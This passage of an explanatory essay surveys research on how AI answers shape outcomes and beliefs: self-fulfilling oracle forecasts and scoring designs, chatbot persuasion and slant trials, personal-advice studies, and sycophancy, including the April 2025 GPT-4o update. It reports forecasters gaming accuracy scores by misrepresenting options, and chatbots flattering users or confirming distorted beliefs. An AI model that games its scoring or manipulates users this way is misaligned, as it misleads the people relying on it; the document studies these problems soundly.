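An oracle with no incentive to cause a collapse can still help cause one through its forecast. Suppose the members are already nervous, and the chance of collapse would be 55% if they heard no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would correctly answer 55%. The board publishes the figure, many members leave because it is above 50%, and the chance of collapse rises to 95%.

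Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A self-consistent forecast, one that would still be correct after publication, would have been 10.5. During training, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

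Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the premise "nobody reads this" knows it is false, so the answer describes a situation that doesn't exist. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what will happen, but it matters less to a board that wants to know how things stand before deciding what to tell the members. Maxwell suggests first asking what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, then asking what will happen if people take some particular action.

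The method also requires that the automatic system be able to score the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. And when an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on people reading the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This limits elaborate manipulation, but even a one-word answer can make itself true, as when investors buy a share because the oracle named it. They advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely.

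### Making forecasters compete

A board could ask what would happen under each of its options, instead of asking what will happen. Because each question specifies the board's choice, the board's reaction no longer interferes with the forecast. However, a forecaster scored for accuracy can gain by misrepresenting an option so that the board rejects it.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose the cooperative's plan A gives a 50% chance of avoiding collapse and plan B only 25%. The board will choose the plan with the better forecast. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. An honest forecaster leads the board to plan A and expects a score of −0.69. If it claims plan A has only a 20% chance, the board chooses plan B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster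 expects −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the best-looking option.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others. With two, each receives its own accuracy score minus its rival's. Choosing a more predictable plan would raise both accuracy scores equally and leave the difference at zero. If one forecaster claims 20% for plan A and the other honestly reports 50%, a board that goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan still chooses A. The dishonest forecaster's accuracy score is then about 0.22 lower than its rival's on average. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can work, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

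Experiments in a small simulated world, with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, agreed with the theory. Hudson deliberately let each forecast's effect on the decision influence training. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the simulated user chose but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

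The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, and these experiments do not show how well the method would work with real advisers. The method also depends on describing the options in enough detail. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant he would enjoy most. If he does not specify the dish, a forecast that he will dislike the meal could come true by leading him to order something cheap.

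The cooperative's board can treat publishing a forecast as one of its options. It could ask for the chance of collapse if it announces 20% and the chance if it announces 95%, and it would learn that either announcement would be correct. It would then have to choose one openly, which seems better than leaving the choice to the scoring rule.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig does not try to stop answers from influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn. He wants to stop the system from choosing among the self-consistent answers. His oracle reports a set of probabilities C that satisfies

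C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

C′ is any smaller set that a reader might take from the answer, including the empty set, and f(C′) is the true chance if people act on it. However the reader narrows the answer, the true chance will still be one that the answer allowed. Every probability in the set would also result from some such reading. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists and proposes reporting it. The calculation starts with the chance when the oracle gives no answer, then adds the chances that result from each possible reading until no new ones appear.

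If the cooperative's chance of collapse without a forecast is 20%, the smallest set contains only 20%, because announcing that figure leaves the chance unchanged. The startup's chance of success without a forecast is 40%, and in Heitzig's calculation the smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values above that. That set leaves out 80% and 90%, although both would be correct if announced. An alternative rule includes every self-consistent forecast and gives 10% to 90%, a range too wide to be of much use to the founder.

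Heitzig accepts that choosing between these rules is a real decision. His method moves that decision from the system to its designers, who must make it before they know whom it will favour. This is an improvement because others can inspect and dispute a published rule. But the paper contains proofs and an example about an invented company, with no evidence of how readers respond to ranges. The method also needs estimates of how people would react to answers they never receive, and Heitzig leaves open how to obtain them.

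### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious current plan for an AI that only answers questions. This Scientist AI would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain the world rather than to please people or achieve results. The training objective would not depend on the effects of the system's answers. It would also have a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. If this works, the system would have no reason to prefer the 95% forecast because it would score better.

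Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a system's forecasts could influence the outcomes, and give predictions about an election as an example. One of their remedies is to have the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. This approach has the same limits as the counterfactual oracle. The other remedy is a guardrail, a second copy of the system that would block an answer likely to influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines.

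Someone has to write the guardrail's guidelines, and blocking an answer also has effects. If the cooperative would face a 55% chance of collapse without any forecast, withholding the correct forecast of 20% would leave its nervous members worse off. As Heitzig describes it, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues handles such choices by separating the part of the system that predicts from the part that decides which answer to release. The rules for releasing answers would be written in advance and open to audit. One suggested rule is to prefer the self-consistent forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, which for the cooperative would presumably be 20%. Most members would welcome that rule, but a buyer hoping to get the building cheaply would not.

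## What a chatbot's answers do to one person's beliefs, 2022 to 2026

Most chatbot answers have a single reader, unlike a forecast about a cooperative, which matters because many people react to it together. Researchers can measure a reader's beliefs before and after an answer, and since 2022 they have done so in two kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse. In one kind, the chatbot leans to one side but isn't told to change anyone's mind, and in the other, researchers tell it to persuade.

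The housing cooperative's chatbot resembles the slanted ones, since nobody instructed it to win the vote. Experiments with chatbots meant to persuade give a rough upper bound on how far one conversation with it could shift people's beliefs, because everything in those experimental conversations was aimed at persuasion.

The comparison groups also differ. Studies of slant usually compare people who used a slanted chatbot with people who used a neutral one or one slanted the other way, which is close to the definition of steering used here. Persuasion trials usually compare the chatbot's users with people who had no persuasive conversation. If two chatbots each moved their users 10 points from that comparison group, in opposite directions, the two sets of users would end up 20 points apart, so a persuasion figure can understate steering. The figure can also overstate steering, because it includes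 changes that any accurate answer would have caused.

### Slanted chatbots with no order to persuade

Some early work was on writing assistants. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested sentences favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Writing a sentence may change a person's view in a way that reading it does not, so this result applies only loosely to question-answering systems.

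In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had participants discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which it was. In the first experiment, participants formed opinions on topics they knew little about, such as covenant marriage and unilateralism. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports a sample of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. People moved towards the model's side even when it was not their own party's. The biased models often swayed people by changing how they framed a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025).

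A chatbot can influence people's policy choices through framing alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending after using a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue around particular values. The researchers controlled the content, and the chatbots used neither misinformation nor open partisanship. People who used a value-framed chatbot changed their budget choices significantly compared with the neutral group. The experiment covered only one policy, and most people have less firm views on the size of a defence budget than on issues such as abortion.

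A Yale study comes closest to everyday use because its chatbots summarized historical events in reply to simple questions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had designed them to. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the shift as subtle and says it occurred even when the summaries were factually accurate. This counts against the accuracy version of the neutral-tool objection. A defender could reply that a good history book would have moved the same readers just as far, so the strength of the evidence depends on what they would otherwise have read.

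None of these experiments shows that a shift in belief lasted beyond the session. But they are evidence against the no-goals version, because slanted answers were enough to shift people's beliefs.

### Detail, confidence and warmth

A preregistered online experiment with 304 people varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Beliefs changed most after detailed answers given with medium confidence. Highly confident answers tended to change how strongly people held a view, but they led fewer people to switch sides. A chatbot that always sounds certain may therefore be less persuasive than one that sounds fairly sure and gives details.

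*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied an assistant's warmth and its references to the user's own life. The 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, though this would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned the assistant, which was based on GPT-5.4 and instructed to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, but not to recommend a decision. These instructions place it somewhere between a slanted chatbot and one told to persuade.

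The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. One version added praise, greetings and emojis, and another explained the arguments using the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Either addition alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on the confidence scale, but an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. The personal references added about 21 words unrelated to the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. The separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

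The style of the answers had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Of those who had approved the budget at first, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as people deferring to an AI over experts. But the assistant's arguments came last, and no group heard the same counterarguments from a person, so part of the effect may come from the arguments and their timing. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to follow it.

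### Deferring to moral advice

Most experiments cannot show whether people deferred to an answer or were convinced by its reasons. Moral advice is a good subject for testing this, because many philosophers think it is fine to take a physicist's word about physics but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so.

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and readers' judgments moved towards whichever advice they saw. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that hardly anyone faces such a choice, so they used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online.

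In their first study, 189 people read either advice to do the generous thing or advice to put themselves first. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. The two groups' judgments differed by about 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. The supposed author did not significantly change this gap, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. They rated the generous advice far higher than the selfish advice (79 against 39 out of 100), so a low opinion of the advice did not stop it from influencing them.

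The second study tested whether people resist a chatbot's influence after it has given them bad advice. Its 490 participants asked questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave either sensible or useless replies. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants. People rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the sensible version's at 38. The chatbot then gave either a selfish or a generous passage of advice, worded the same in both versions, about a dilemma that participants had already judged once. The selfish and generous passages pushed people's judgments about 24 points apart when they came from the sensible version and about 29 points apart when they came from the useless one.

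The difference between 24 and 29 may be due to chance, but the estimate is imprecise enough that an adviser's record could still matter somewhat. The gaps are probably larger than usual, because Landes and colleagues chose two dilemmas on which the advice had worked well in the first study.

In the third study, 663 people saw only selfish advice, in one of three versions. The first gave good reasons. The second recommended selling online and restated the situation. The third gave absurd reasons, for example that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price. The second version moved judgments about 7 points in the selfish direction, and the version with good reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points the other way.

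Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if so, defer to it. Such a check falls short of the conscientious judgment Zagzebski required, since participants in the second study followed an adviser whose advice they had just rated as terrible.

Another possible reading of the third study is that the recommendation directed readers' attention and they then convinced themselves. The version without reasons still mentioned both prices, and a reader who sees "sell for more money" next to $200 and $300 can supply the reason herself. Krügel and colleagues found in 2026, with a different dilemma, that adding a short justification did not make advice more persuasive. That result supports Landes and colleagues but doesn't rule out this reading.

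*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its 165 participants in Russia answered moral dilemmas aloud, most of them after hearing answers that went against what people there usually think. These answers came from six actors on a video call, a supposed AI that only stated its choice, or a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. People conformed considerably more when the AI gave reasons (an effect of 0.80 standard deviations), at a level close to that of people who heard the actors.

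The difference may come from how strange the answer was. Wanting $300 rather than $200 needs no explanation, so good reasons add little. An answer that most people would consider wrong looks like a mistake until the adviser explains it. If so, people are most likely to defer to a plausible answer, and the cooperative's "Repair is the safer choice" and "Selling is the safer choice" are both plausible.

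### What makes a persuading chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest trials of chatbots instructed to persuade, published as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

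A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

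Across the instructions given to the models, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, going from 10 claims to 25 would add 4.5 points. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Giving the models personal details about the user, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

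Training affected how persuasive a chatbot was more than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In 2012, Yudkowsky worried about programs that select their output by its predicted effect on the user. The trial shows that such a program can be built on a modest budget and can work without having preferences of its own.

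The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% rated more true than false, but the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive moved users by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

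False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one large model to invent evidence made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that produces many arguments quickly probably runs out of good ones and continues with worse ones. If so, a persuader that made only true claims could still be quite effective given enough of them, but these trials did not test one.

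Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published in the same month. Voters exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. Roughly a third of the effects remained more than a month later.

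Facts about policy were more persuasive than talk about the candidates' characters. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign. The experiment on disclosure cards suggests that an equally one-sided reply would have more effect on people who had not been warned that it would try to persuade them.

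Some experiments found conversation less persuasive. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than political video advertisements typically have, but *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two directly among 5,267 people and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive clearly improved on a generic one. The *Science* trials agree on tailoring but not on interaction, perhaps because they used newer models and much larger samples.

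Chatbots may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 made people less sure of their political views but not more sure. If the same holds for other views, a chatbot that argues for repairing the building would mainly affect members who want to sell. Two chatbots arguing opposite sides would also leave their users closer together than the sum of their separate effects suggests, at least among people who already had firm views.

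### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing how persuasive a skilled person could be in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited people to compete with several leading models at persuading participants in live typed conversations about British politics. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

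The human persuaders ranged from crowd workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
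| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The coaching gave debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching led them to make more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average by more than chance would explain.

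The AI lost its advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was as persuasive as the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mostly from supplying more material in the time available. The debaters might have done better in speech or with notes to paste in, which the platform did not allow.

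Participants were bad at spotting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned just as much when claims were inaccurate. This weakens the user-decides version of the objection, because participants were free to reject any claim but could not tell which ones to reject.

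Changing an opinion does not always change what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied 14,779 British adults and measured actions such as signing a real petition with their name and email address. According to the comparison with expert humans, effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action.

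In their own test of behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, talking with a professional canvasser, or having an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. However, people decide differently about a £1 bonus than about a monthly payment from their own account.

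In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The AI's remaining 1.9-point effect is evidence of a lasting change, since few people would still be trying to please the researchers after ten months, but it is only about a seventh of the effect measured right after the conversation.

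### Correcting false beliefs and learning about politics

The same ability can leave people better informed. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence, while a control group talked with it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and Landes and colleagues note that the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. In the later experiments described above, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without counterevidence, so it seems to come mostly from facts.

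Such corrections are mostly not steering, as explained earlier. They also faded less than the political effects, possibly because people hold on to a decisive fact once they learn it, but someone who hears thirty good arguments for a tax will soon hear some against it.

Costello and colleagues reported in 2026, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, that the same method can spread conspiracy beliefs when the chatbot is instructed to promote them. The user's protection therefore comes from the model's instructions and accuracy, since conversation itself favours neither truth nor falsehood.

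People must also be willing to listen to a chatbot for it to change their beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. It tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation, with instructions to argue for the consensus among economists and not to fabricate evidence. Suspicion of bias can thus make people resist sound corrections as well as slanted answers.

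Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, randomly assigned people to research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web (Luettgau and colleagues, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Across trials with 2,858 participants in total, both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

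This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots simply misinform voters. It is weaker evidence about slant, because a knowledge test measures whether people's beliefs are true, and members who read either of the cooperative's two notices would pass it. To detect steering, researchers would also have to ask participants which policy they now preferred.

### From a paid conversation to ordinary life

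The follow-up results partly support the many-sources version of the objection. About a third of the effect on political views remained after a month, and about a seventh after ten months. The experiments cannot show why the rest faded. Other sources may have countered the chatbot's arguments, as defenders of this version would expect. Or people may have forgotten the arguments, which would have happened even to someone with no other sources.

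Fading matters less when a decision comes soon after the answer. The cooperative's members vote within weeks of reading the notice, and if the argument for selling stops convincing them after the building is sold, it is too late to change their vote. For choices like this, the immediate effects are more relevant, with some allowance for fading before the decision.

How many people have such a conversation is at least as important as how persuasive it is. Suppose a tenth of voters talk to a chatbot with an effect of 13 points shortly before an election, and every chatbot favours the same side. The average voter then moves by

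0.1 × 13 = 1.3 points.

If the conversations took place ten months earlier and 1.9 points remain, the average shift is 0.19 points. Both figures would be smaller if chatbots leaned in different directions. They are points on an attitude scale, so they are a poor guide to how many people would vote differently.

People in these experiments had conversations they might not have had in ordinary life. The researchers chose the topic, paid people to take part and gave them a chatbot that argued for one side for ten or fifteen minutes. Both of Hackenburg's teams acknowledge that few people would seek out a long political argument with a machine. A campaign that wanted to use such a chatbot would first have to get people to talk to it.

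People who choose to consult a chatbot might be easier or harder to influence than participants in persuasion trials. Having a question suggests that they are undecided and interested in the answer, which could make them easier to influence. But they can also word the question themselves, ask for the other side, or stop reading early, and ordinary replies are usually much shorter and more balanced than those in the trials. The experiments on slanted answers are closer to this situation, but they are smaller and don't follow participants after the session.

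The trials also don't show what happens when someone returns to the same chatbot every day. Repeated answers with the same slant might renew an effect before it fades or add to it, or people might notice the pattern and discount it. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future work. To answer it, researchers would have to follow people for months, give different groups accurate answers with different slants, and let them use any other sources they like.

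## Personal decisions and values in everyday use, 2025 and 2026

Outside persuasion trials, people ask chatbots their own questions, often about a marriage, an illness or a job. Everyday use is therefore a fairer test of the claim that users choose what to ask and make their own decisions. It is also harder to study, because researchers rarely see what people do after a chat or know what they would have done without it.

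### A trial of personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British public. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed its advice.

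Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users do not consider the possible consequences when deciding how much to rely on the chatbot, though someone with a serious problem also has more reason to act.

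The researchers gave the chatbot personal details, such as age and questionnaire answers, for half of the people seeking advice. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests they weren't only reporting what they had already planned to do.

People who discussed a problem ended up no better off than the control group, who chatted about hobbies. Their well-being scores were slightly lower right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice they got reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

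These results rely on people's own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. The trial shows that people act on a chatbot's advice, though about a quarter do not. It does not measure steering, because the researchers never gave people with the same problem different but equally defensible recommendations.

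### Lost judgment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that no researcher had arranged, all from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, with data that outsiders cannot inspect. However, the authors published their classification instructions, and some of their findings are unflattering to the company.

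Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. By values they mean principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. A transcript seldom shows a person's values or what she did next, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

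One Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What may be distorted | What the model looked for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms unfounded beliefs or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
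| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the chatbot | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The model rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health or society and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

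Conversations more often had the potential to distort something when users treated the chatbot as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it to get through the day, or were in vulnerable circumstances such as a crisis. Severe vulnerability was the most common of these, at about 1 in 300 conversations. The potential for distortion was also more frequent when each characteristic was more pronounced. Part of this link may come from the method, since the same model rated both the user's characteristics and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, and a desperate message could raise all its ratings at once.

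In conversations where users' beliefs were at risk, the chatbot usually endorsed what the user already thought, most often about another person's thoughts or feelings. It seldom invented facts outright. In conversations about values, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what they deserved. In conversations about actions, it typically wrote complete messages, which users appeared to send unchanged.

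In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief under the chatbot's influence, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, the chatbot seemed to have led users to act in ways that did not fit their values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the chatbot and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

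Anthropic emphasises that these users gave up their agency voluntarily. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. A defender of the user-decides version could say much the same. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deferring to someone can be harmless, as when a child follows a parent's guidance. But having the final say did not protect the users who regretted their messages, because they used it before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They had chosen the question, read the draft and pressed "send" themselves, yet they did not recognise the result as their own.

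### How users rated these conversations

Users can rate Claude's replies thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was below average when users showed signs of having made a judgment or taken an action that was not true to their values.

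User satisfaction ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, a person who wrongly believes that her colleagues are spying on her doesn't know that anything went wrong, and she may feel grateful to the chatbot that confirmed her belief. Satisfaction ratings are therefore least informative about errors that users cannot recognize.

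In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and rose sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. New Claude models came out shortly before the rise, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

### What a model's ratings cannot show

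Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Even a small error rate matters when a problem is rare. The model rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it had wrongly given this rating to just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

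The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow users over time or compare them with people who received different answers. Disempowerment is also different from steering. An accurate but selective answer can steer people without giving them a false belief, which leaves no distorted belief for the model to report. Steering could be much more common than these rates suggest, but the rates could also include people who would have reached the same conclusion after talking to a friend.

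### How agreement strengthens a belief

Sycophancy can turn a conversation into a loop, in which the user's view shapes the answer and the answer makes the user surer of her view. Suppose a member of the cooperative is 60% sure that the treasurer is hiding unpaid bills. She describes her suspicions to a chatbot, and it agrees. If she takes it for an independent adviser that is right three times in four, its agreement should triple her odds:

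0.6/0.4 × 3 = 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%.

She returns with another detail, the chatbot agrees again, and by the same reasoning she becomes 93% confident. But suppose the chatbot agrees with 90% of people whose suspicions are right and 80% of those whose suspicions are wrong. Its agreement is very weak evidence, and the first reply should have raised her confidence only from 60% to about 63%. She mistakenly counts her own opinion again each time the chatbot repeats it.

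A sycophantic chatbot may give two people opposite answers to the same question because it responds to cues about what each hopes to hear. Unlike in the narrow search effect, the question itself need not be one-sided.

The Claude.ai conversations partly fit this description. When beliefs were at risk, users mostly sought confirmation and built on it, and the potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. When values or actions were at risk, the potential more often stayed level, and users came back for a verdict or a script at each new step.

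### The GPT-4o update and what came after

Training can add a second feedback loop if developers reward the replies that users like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

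OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in tests before release, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead.

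The episode partly supports the user-decides version, because users noticed the flattery and their complaints helped end it. But they noticed it because it was extreme and sudden. A user who encountered a milder tendency to agree from her first conversation would have nothing to compare it with.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training a chatbot with a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer, favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such a reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected those that scored highest with a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so training with the model would probably not have caused the problem, but it would not have removed it either.

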